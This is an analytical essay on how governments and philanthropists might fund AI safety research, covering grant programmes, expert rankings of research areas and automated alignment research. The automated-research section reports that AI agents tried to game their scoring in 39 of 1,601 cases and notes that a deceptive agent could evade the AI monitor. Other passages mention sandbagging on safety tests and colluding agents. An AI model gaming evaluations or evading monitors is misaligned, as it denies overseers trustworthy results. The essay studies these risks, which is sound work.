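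Rapid growth in research funding can cause problems when it stops, as happened at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research. Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget from about $13.7 billion in fiscal 1998 to about $27.1 billion in fiscal 2003. Growth then almost stopped, and inflation began to reduce what the money could buy.

By then, universities had built laboratories and hired researchers who needed grants to stay employed. More researchers applied, while many of the grants NIH had awarded during the boom still had years to run and used up much of the budget. The success rate for research project grant applications fell from about 30 per cent in 2003 to about 20 per cent in 2006, according to NIH figures. The budget was still almost twice its 1998 level, but many young scientists had a worse chance of winning a grant than before the doubling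 began.

Doubling in five years means growing by about 15 per cent a year, which is slow for AI safety. Philanthropic funding for the field may more than triple in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions for AI resilience, so more growth may follow. A large short-term government programme on top of this would worsen both the hiring rush and any later collapse.

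The NIH example is therefore a better argument for steady funding than for small budgets. A programme that grows from $50 million to $150 million over five years and then stays there gives universities time to train people and a reason to keep them, while a single grant round of $500 million provides neither. Governments struggle to promise steady funding when legislators set budgets each year, but they can commit the money for a multi-year grant at the start, or phase out a programme gradually.

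### A $160 million grant

Recent grants suggest that the field can absorb more money than its headcount implies. In July 2026, a new non-profit called Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving for alignment research. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). The grant is four times what Coefficient expected to award through its 2025 open call for technical safety.

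Resolution was about a month old, and its grant from Coefficient was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation. It plans to pay well above the usual rates at non-profits and universities, though it will not match the equity that leading AI companies offer. It will also spend heavily on computing, both for experiments on small and medium-sized models and for AI systems that help with theoretical research. A small budget will fund grants to researchers elsewhere.

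Resolution will get $108 million of the grant in any case, and another $52 million depending on its success in hiring and its need for computing. This is a sensible arrangement because the funder doesn't have to guess in advance how fast the organisation can grow. At the earlier assumption of $500,000 per researcher per year, the guaranteed money would pay for about 43 researchers for five years, and the conditional money would pay for about 21 more.

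The grant shows that a funder could find an organisation willing to take $160 million, but it does not yet show that the money will produce useful research. Resolution has one funder, and its hiring could simply draw people away from other safety groups. It describes turning extra capital into safety progress as a challenge for the whole field. The grant is still good evidence that a non-profit can at least plan to spend such a sum.

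Smaller groups have also found uses for funding. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from the Alignment Project.

### Buying research with computing power

A funder can also pay for AI agents to do some of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a test of this, done in an Anthropic fellowship programme. If agents can do useful safety research, the field's spending is less limited by the number of human researchers.

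They chose ten known problems with AI models, such as deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each problem, they picked a small, openly available model that had it. Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that would fix the problem.

Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results, so each could build on the others' findings.

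The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a model's score from 40 to 70 per cent, for example, closed half the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. An agent got zero if there was even one test on which its method did not improve the model, so good results on the other tests could not make up for it.

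The agents improved the models on all ten problems. They closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. This is encouraging because a method that only exploited quirks in the original tests would probably have failed on new ones.

Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. This comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of many attempts and the human figure is an average. The agents' best method on deception did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

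The researchers also had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try about 150 methods per problem. Some of those methods would score well by luck, which inflates the agents' best result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

A separate comparison is better evidence on whether agents need expert guidance. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas the human researchers had written and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. For problems with clear tests, a shortage of computing power may therefore matter more than a shortage of experts with good ideas.

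### What the automated research cost

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. But the $4 covers only the use of Claude, not the chips for training the small models or the time people spent designing the experiment.

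Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which nine agents spent a total of 800 hours looking for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. They achieved 97 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who worked for seven days. The full cost, including model training, was about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At that price, $100 million would buy about 4.5 million hours of automated research.

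Not all of those hours would be useful. When Anthropic tried the best method from the April experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one method, so the trial was limited, but it shows that success on small models may not carry over to the ones people use.

The August study included a more successful test on a large model. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. But the agent was trying to raise its score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence than success on an unseen test would be.

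On the small models, the agents' methods also reduced the ability to follow detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their tests could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. They did not check whether the improvements would last if a developer trained the models further on other tasks.

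A monitoring system found that agents had tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent tested the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the attempts became a winning method. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8 and relied partly on agents revealing their plans in their written reasoning. A more deceptive agent might escape detection, and a funder running millions of hours of research could not practically check everything by hand.

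The main limit is that both experiments used problems that a computer could score. Agents cannot improve a model this way if nobody has a test for the failure, which is often the case for dangers that have not appeared yet. Other failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for several days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow automated safety research compared with capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

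People still have to build and check the tests. In the August study, Chen and colleagues read about 25 sample questions and 25 model answers for each candidate test before deciding whether to use it. Anthropic suggests that evaluating results, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. A government that wanted to spend heavily on automated research would therefore need to hire people to design tests first. Unless it used open models, much of the remaining money would go to the AI companies whose systems it wanted to make safer.

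## Which kinds of safety research should public money go to?

Public money probably does the most good in research that could prevent serious harm, has a fair chance of progress, would not attract company funding and does little to make AI systems more capable. Independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities and research on how AI agents affect one another both look promising by these criteria. Refining the training methods behind today's chatbots looks much worse. More detailed rankings are unreliable because they rely on a few experts' judgments of fields they know well and often work in.

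### Combining the four tests

A calculation with invented numbers shows how to combine the tests. Suppose that solving a research problem would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, and a $10 million grant would raise the chance of solving it by one percentage point. The grant's expected benefit is then $100 million. If companies would have done 80 per cent of the work anyway, the public money adds only $20 million of benefit. If the research also does $15 million of harm by speeding up the arrival of dangerous systems, the remaining benefit is $5 million, half the cost of the grant.

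Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence. But the calculation multiplies importance, chance of progress and neglect by companies, so an area that scores close to zero on one of them is a bad choice however well it does on the other two. Capability spillover, unlike a low score on these factors, can make a grant do more harm than good.

### What 53 experts thought

The best available ranking, from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues' *Expert Survey* (2025), covers only importance and chance of progress. The team invited 515 researchers to take part between December 2024 and March 2025. Most of those invited had published in the areas concerned, and 53 responded. About half of the respondents who described their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

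Respondents chose the areas they knew from a list of 105 research areas and rated their agreement with two statements about each, from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning over 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second, on the chance of progress, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings, for a maximum score of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

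| Rank | Research area | Importance | Chance of progress | Score | People marking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
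| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| 44 | Access control for AI models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 45 | AI designs that allow safety proofs | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| 69 | Training models on feedback from other AI systems | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Evaluation and monitoring fill most of the top places, while general theory about how neural networks learn is at the bottom. The two-year limit puts theory at a disadvantage because it often takes longer to produce useful results.

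The exact order means little for areas that only three or four people scored. For example, if one of the three people who scored the weapons evaluations had given one point less on each question, the area's score would have been 17.3 and it would have fallen from second place to 14th.

The firmest result is for detecting hidden capabilities, for example in a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test. More respondents rated this area than any other, and they agreed most closely, with ratings typically about half a point from the average on a five-point scale. Respondents disagreed most about AI designs that allow safety proofs, where ratings were typically about 1.7 points from the average. This area averaged 3.92 for importance, but some experts thought it very promising and others thought it nearly worthless.

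All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this to mean that funders have plenty of good options. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because respondents mostly rated areas close to their own work and had an interest in rating them highly.

A low mark for progress can also mean that $10 million isn't enough. Access control (deciding who and what can reach a model) got one of the highest marks for importance and one of the lowest for progress. Several other kinds of security engineering scored similarly, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, multi-year programmes for them. A government with $100 million to spend should therefore not simply fund research areas in order of rank.

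Some respondents warned that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with those for surveillance, so they wanted funders to favour monitoring systems that governments don't control directly.

### What companies leave out

Delaney and colleagues provide the best evidence on which research areas are neglected, although their count of company papers stops in July 2024. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, then searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They put each of the 80 papers in the category that fitted it best. Two categories, multi-agent safety and AI control (ways to limit the damage a misaligned model can do), had no papers.

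Delaney and colleagues also considered how reputation, regulation and product quality would affect a company's interest in each area.

| Research area | Papers | Why a company would pay for it | What it might avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Makes products more helpful | Speculative methods, such as debate between AI systems |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may lead to better models | Methods that make stricter regulation practical |
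| Robustness | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses, such as surgery | Publishing details that could help attackers |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators | Evaluations that its own models might fail |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Weak reasons, since limits could make agents less useful | Much of the subject |

The evaluations row shows that neglect depends on more than the number of papers. A company has good reasons to evaluate its models but also a reason to make the evaluations easy. Paying an outside firm does not fully solve this, because firms that design easier evaluations may get more work. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggest that governments and philanthropists support evaluation research regardless of how much companies do.

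Google DeepMind has published research on multi-agent safety since 2024, so the count of zero in that category is out of date. The company had also endorsed AI control by 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues, so Delaney and colleagues' decision to leave AI control off their list of areas likely to stay neglected looks sound so far. A funder should repeat the count before relying on it, especially for subjects that have become commercially important.

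### The $10 million call for multi-agent research

Multi-agent safety has since attracted its own funding call. On 11 June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for researchers worldwide. The other funders are the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that backs high-risk research. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is also supporting the call.

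The research is about how agents deployed by different people or companies interact. Testing each agent separately can miss dangers that arise only from these interactions. For example, several agents might each do a harmless-looking part of a harmful task, so a filter checking each agent finds nothing wrong. Agents could also collude, or an error could spread from one to the next.

Researchers could apply for work in four areas:

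- **Test environments**, such as simulated marketplaces where many agents trade.
- **The science of agent networks**, including how groups gain abilities that no single member has.
- **Infrastructure**, such as ways for an agent to prove its identity or keep a promise.
- **Oversight and control**, such as tracing a failure back to the agent that caused it.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* emphasizes the test environments because, without realistic ones, researchers cannot easily compare results in the other three areas. It also gives a reason to work on infrastructure soon: developers are quickly adopting shared agent protocols that tend to be designed more for usefulness than for security, and a widely used protocol is hard to replace.

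Grants are either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million, and last one or two years. The fund would pay for 10 projects at $1 million each or about 33 at $300,000 each. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders planned to announce the winners in the autumn.

Public funders could copy a test from the selection criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, in which reviewers ask whether a clear market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Applying this test to each project is better than declaring a whole field neglected, because companies will presumably pay to solve some of the field's problems, such as their own agents losing customers' money. The published criteria do not mention the possibility that safety research will also improve AI capabilities. For example, a realistic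 simulated marketplace built to study safety could also help a company train more effective agents.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

A project can claim to improve safety when it has mainly produced a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this problem in the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers use to measure safety. They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects like mathematics, medicine and common sense. They weighted the benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results on which the models differ most. This one score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results.

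They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings matched. The measure is called Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it equals:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. If the two lists rank five models identically except that the second and third swap places, the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90 per cent. A negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

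Two widely used alignment benchmarks measure much the same thing as capability benchmarks. Scores on MT-Bench, which uses AI models to grade answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with general capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the correlation was 62.1 per cent. Ordinary capability benchmarks averaged 67.5 per cent, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40 per cent as low. A developer could therefore raise its alignment scores by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

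This is a good reason to distrust those two benchmarks as measures of safety, but it doesn't show that alignment research is useless. Both give higher scores to answers that people like, and neither is designed to test whether a model behaves badly when it thinks nobody is checking. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either, because a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one.

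A public funder could ask grantees to compare their results with what capability alone would predict. Suppose a new method produces a model that scores 70 on a safety benchmark, while other models of the same capability average 68. The funder would credit the method with 2 points, even if the developer's previous model scored only 50.

Some writers think a safety method that also improves products is better than one that doesn't. *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses "alignment tax" to mean the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. A method with a negative tax would make the system safer and more capable, so developers would have a commercial reason to use it. The essay accepts that safetywashing is a real concern and that robust methods of this kind don't yet exist.

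*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* is more optimistic and lists ten papers as evidence that safety methods can improve performance. At least one of them, "Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF", is, judging by its title, about reducing a loss of performance, which is a weaker result than removing it. The essay also notes that the price of solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30, and predicts that investment will lower the cost of alignment too. That could happen, but alignment researchers have no measure of progress as clear as dollars per watt.

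Most grants probably have little direct effect on the speed of AI development. If developers spend $70 billion a year on research, a $10 million grant adds less than 0.02 per cent to that total. Occasionally, one idea has a much larger effect than its funding would suggest, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did.

Some safety research can also bring dangerous systems sooner by making models more capable. Suppose a safety problem needs ten years of work because each step depends on the one before. A new method that shortens this work by six months but brings dangerous systems forward by a year leaves researchers six months worse off. So a funder should be most careful with methods that would make every leading model more capable, and can worry less about narrow tools such as a jailbreak detector.

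### Weapons evaluations or multi-agent security?

Suppose a government has $10 million and must choose between research on multi-agent security and evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The spillover row in this table is a judgement, because the survey did not ask about spillovers.

| Test | Weapons evaluations | Multi-agent security |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 4.67 out of 5 | 4.57 out of 5 |
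| Chance of progress | 4.33 out of 5 | 4.00 out of 5 |
| Neglect | 9 company papers on all safety evaluations | None on any multi-agent safety, but interest has grown since |
| Spillover | Low, though results could help people who want weapons | Moderate, since secure agents are easier to sell |

If the first two marks are multiplied, weapons evaluations lead multi-agent work by about 10 per cent. That lead would disappear if companies would do just under a tenth of the evaluation work anyway and none of the multi-agent work. These calculations are rough because survey marks aren't exact quantities and the first score comes from only three people.

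The type of work is a better guide to what a government should fund. Companies' own weapons evaluations can't replace independent ones, and governments have classified knowledge that few outsiders can use. These evaluations therefore suit a government institute that can keep dangerous results secret. Multi-agent security needs shared test environments and many different ideas, so it suits open grants to universities and non-profits. A government with only a grant programme should probably choose multi-agent security, while one with a secure testing institute has a strong case for funding the evaluations.

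### The case for studying whole systems

All four tests assume that a funder is choosing between technical projects. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, Delft University of Technology researcher Roel Dobbe argues that this is too narrow. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that studies how accidents arise from machines, people and organisations working together.

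Dobbe mainly argues that a reliable model is not necessarily safe. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still help a government persecute people. A safe system can also include unreliable components. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. A hospital uses AI to summarise patients' notes. The model makes a dangerous mistake in 1 per cent of summaries, and staff catch 90 per cent of those mistakes, so 1 summary in 1,000 could harm a patient.

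| Change | Dangerous mistakes | Share staff miss | Mistakes that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Better model | 0.5% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Better checks | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Better model, but staff check less | 0.5% | 30% | 1.5 in 1,000 |

In the last row, the model improves but patients are less safe because staff have come to trust it, so a funder who measured only the model would record a success.

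A funder that accepted Dobbe's view would pay for teams of engineers, social scientists and hospital staff to work out how mistakes could reach patients, and for redesigning the software, training and work procedures that let those mistakes through. It would also spend some money on simpler, specialised models for critical uses, because Dobbe thinks general-purpose systems are too complex for anyone to understand well enough. UK AISI's systemic safety grants already support some research on the settings where people use AI.

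*Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a related argument from within the AI safety field, says that technical advances can help or harm depending on who receives them and how they use them, so researchers should consider both before they publish.

The expert survey can't show whether Dobbe is right, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out research on social factors. His approach is strongest where a funder knows how people will use a system, as in a hospital or a power grid. It is much harder to apply to a model that anyone can download, including someone who wants to build a weapon. It also relies on people noticing when something goes wrong, and a model that deceives its users could prevent that. Detecting deception remains a technical problem, so Dobbe's argument is a better reason to add research on social factors to a public programme than to replace technical research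 with it.

### One big bet or many small ones

Britain is trying both approaches. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme concentrates on mathematical methods, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams that include specialists in formal verification, or proving that software meets a precise specification. Formal verification is close to the area on which the surveyed experts disagreed most. The Alignment Project spreads its money much more widely. Its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

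Those projects cover fields from economics to cryptography. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, wants to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as AI advances.

Which approach is better depends on how much a small grant can achieve. Suppose $50 million gives one line of research a 20 per cent chance of solving an important problem. The table shows the chance of at least one success if the same money is split equally between five lines.

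| Chance of success with $10 million | Chance that at least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|
| 3% | 14% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 41% |

Splitting the money is worse in the first row, slightly better in the second and twice as good in the third. These figures assume that the five lines of research succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, for instance that researchers can trust what a model writes about its own reasoning, splitting the money provides much less protection.

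Where experts disagree strongly, a funder can start with small grants and save most of the money for the methods that work. This approach suits safety proofs and new alignment methods, because a cheap early experiment can show whether an idea deserves more funding. It works much less well for security engineering, because an attacker can steal a model through a single unprotected entry point.

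## What do competitive grants and free computing time achieve?

Competitive grants are the usual way for a government to back many lines of research at once. A funder publishes a call describing the research it wants, researchers send in proposals, and experts help the funder choose. Recent competitions have brought economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists into AI safety, but there is little evidence about results yet because many projects are still running. Free computing time can let university researchers run experiments they could not otherwise afford, but it does not give them access to models that companies keep private.

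### From call to award

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and UK AISI have both run competitions for safety research, with quite different rules. The table draws on NSF's call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), and two AISI guides for applicants, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

| | NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | UK AISI, Alignment Project |
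|---|---|---|
| Usual grant | Up to $1.5M over up to four years | £50,000 to £1M over 6 to 24 months |
| First application | 15-page project description | Up to 1,200 words on the problem, timetable and budget |
| Reviewers | Usually 3 to 10 outside experts | UK AISI's researchers, then an independent panel |
| Planned time from deadline to decision | Six months | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Feedback after rejection | Full reviews, without names | None |
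| Reporting | Yearly reports, a final report and a public summary | Usually monthly calls and a final report |

At NSF, a programme officer picks the reviewers, considers their advice and recommends which proposals to fund. A more senior official then decides. At UK AISI, applicants who pass the first stage spend about four weeks improving their proposal with one of the institute's researchers, called a research sponsor. The sponsor does not sit on the final panel, because people tend to favour proposals they have helped with.

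The short first stage saves applicants a lot of work. Suppose a short application takes two days to write and a full one takes 15. If 800 teams apply and 100 reach the second stage, the applications take 3,100 days in total. If all 800 teams had to write a full application, they would take 12,000 days, or about 55 years of one person's working time.

The drawback is that UK AISI rejects most applicants after reading very little. It planned to announce its shortlist only a week after the deadline. If two people each spent 20 minutes reading each of 800 applications, it would take 533 hours, or a full week's work for about 13 people.

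UK AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. A university can cover salaries until the money arrives. A new non-profit that spends £40,000 a month needs at least that much in the bank before it can start, so the rule favours established institutions.

### Can reviewers pick the best proposals?

Most of the evidence comes from American medical research. In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores for over 130,000 NIH grants with the papers and patents that followed. Grants scored one standard deviation worse had 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. The link remained after they accounted for each researcher's past record, so reviewers were judging more than reputation.

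Reviewers are much worse at ranking strong proposals. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the grants with scores in the best 20 per cent and found that the scores poorly predicted which grants would produce the most-cited work. Many competitions have to choose among proposals in that range. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications that had all eventually won funding. The scores seemed to depend more on who read an application than on what it proposed.

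AI safety reviewers probably do no better than medical reviewers, who can look back on decades of results. The AI safety experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey disagreed about whether safety proofs were very promising or nearly worthless.

If reviewers cannot rank the good proposals, a funder could draw lots among them, as New Zealand's Health Research Council does for its Explorer grants. UK AISI's Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. It could have funded the 30 that reviewers liked best, rejected the 20 with the most serious faults and drawn the other 30 at random from the remaining 51. This would have given unfashionable ideas a fairer chance. Because the draw would be random, comparing its 30 winners with the 21 losers a few years later would also give some idea of what the grants achieved, although 51 projects is a small sample. Someone would still need to check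 proposals for capability spillover before the draw.

There is also a case for awarding grants faster. Fast Grants, a private fund for Covid-19 research, promised decisions within 48 hours when it opened in 2020. *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (Collison, Cowen and Hsu, 2021) reports that 64 per cent of the recipients who answered a survey said the work would not have happened without the grant. This is weak evidence, since grateful recipients have a reason to say so. But speed matters for some AI safety research. A study of how one model fails could be out of date after a six-month review, while a mathematical theory of deception probably would not be.

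UK AISI's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and was designed to take about 8 to 10 weeks from application to decision, according to AISI's *Grants*. AISI also asks applicants to propose research that would not happen without the money. Applicants can easily claim this, but the criterion at least gives reviewers a reason to consider whether a grant would merely replace other funding.

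### What NSF's $10.9 million paid for

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects, averaging about $1 million each. The total is close to one year's planned budget, so it probably covers only one of the programme's two rounds.

The wording of the call had a large effect on what NSF got. NSF asked for systems with rigorous evidence of safety, and gave examples such as healthcare, finance and autonomous machines. Most of the winners study robots, vehicles, power grids and similar systems. A Princeton team, for example, is developing a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes if necessary. University of Virginia researchers are creating rare but realistic traffic situations to find faults in self-driving software.

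Judging by NSF's summaries, only two of the 11 projects focus on generative AI, one at Harvard and the other at UCLA and the University of Illinois. The other nine could prevent accidents, and some of their methods may apply more widely. But a funder worried mainly about advanced general-purpose models would have needed a narrower call for proposals.

NSF excluded research on securing AI systems against attackers, which would rule out much of the work on jailbreaks. It also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by raising a system's ordinary performance. Other funders could copy this second rule as a simple safeguard against paying for capabilities research presented as safety research.

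It is too early to know what the programme achieved. NSF said the programme would count as a success if developers could explain why their systems were safe in unpredictable conditions and back this up with rigorous evidence. Counting papers would not show whether that has happened. Grantees must publish a summary of their results within 120 days of the end of their grant. Projects can last three or four years, so if the first ones began in late 2023, they would end in late 2026 or late 2027.

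The call only ever covered two rounds, and NSF has since archived it. This does not mean that NSF cancelled the programme early, but a team whose work goes well will have to find its next grant elsewhere.

### The Alignment Project's 60 grants

The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new backers had raised that to £27 million by February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so the success rate was at most 7.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for NIH applicants in 2006.

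The extra £12 million is better evidence than the large number of applications that the field could use much more money, since some applications may have been weak or only loosely related to AI safety. The average grant was about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. UK AISI considered another 27 worth funding.

The grants have attracted established researchers from other fields. For example, economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, including whether making a system forget things is useful. Ben Van Roy of Stanford will develop a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

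At least one project could also make AI more capable. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make the results of training easier to predict, so that developers can steer models away from misaligned behaviour. They will also test whether a change to a model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers may adopt the change for commercial reasons, whether or not it makes their models safer.

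The grants do less to train new researchers. UK AISI recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months, and that those it funded directly last only 4 to 6 months. It preferred work to start within about two weeks of signing, though it allowed extra time for recruitment. A grant could support a doctoral student for only part of a four-year degree. These terms suit a professor who already has a team, while NSF's longer grants give a university more time to recruit and train one.

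### Why there was no second round in summer 2026

In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI had posted a notice on the *Alignment Project* website saying that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason.

Staff departures may have contributed. Geoffrey Irving, a research director at UK AISI, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a non-profit for alignment research. In June, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment start-up, formed the organisation now called Resolution, as Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026). The alignment team also advised the Alignment Project's grantees, so a second round would have added work for a team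 that was losing people. The money may also have run out, since UK AISI had already awarded the full £27 million. UK AISI has not confirmed either explanation on the project's website.

Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Philanthropy may therefore have weakened a public programme by giving its staff a better-funded place to work. The field may still gain, because those researchers are still working on alignment. Outside academics are the most likely to lose. UK AISI had told them they could revise a rejected proposal and try again in a later round.

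### Small grants for systemic safety

UK AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, supported 20 projects with up to £200,000 each for 12 months, or at most £4 million in total. My Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* describes the grants as exploratory and open to businesses, charities and public bodies as well as universities. The lead applicant had to be based in the UK.

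The projects covered subjects such as misinformation and protecting critical infrastructure, according to Granted AI's *UK AISI awards 20 systemic AI safety grants*. Only some of this work is technical AI safety research.

UK AISI planned to offer larger grants later to develop the research further. This design is sensible because, in Howell's study of American energy firms, the first, smaller grants achieved much more per dollar than the later, larger ones. But it depends on the later grants being available when the first projects finish. UK AISI also encouraged applicants it had turned down for a systemic safety grant to apply to the Alignment Project, but they cannot currently do so.

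### What did OpenAI get for £5.6 million?

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) backed the Alignment Project from its launch, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund and enough for about 12 grants of average size.

According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company did not influence the selection process, and its money allowed UK AISI to fund more projects that had already passed review. The timing supports this, since UK AISI had planned to make its decisions by mid-November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its contribution.

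A company that funds grants can influence research without choosing who wins them. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do work that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders should explore theory and unconventional ideas. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves OpenAI to study its own models. A public fund that hopes for another donation might hesitate to ask for research that could embarrass the donor.

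NSF had stricter rules for its philanthropic partners in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. Staff from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review process and read anonymous reviews, but NSF made the decisions. These staff could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

The Alignment Project lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, and grantees own what they invent. But any limits on publication depend on the funder and the project, and UK AISI advises researchers to check these with the funder before releasing results. Such limits could let a company that funds research delay bad news about its own products, though the published rules and announcements contain no evidence that any company has done so.

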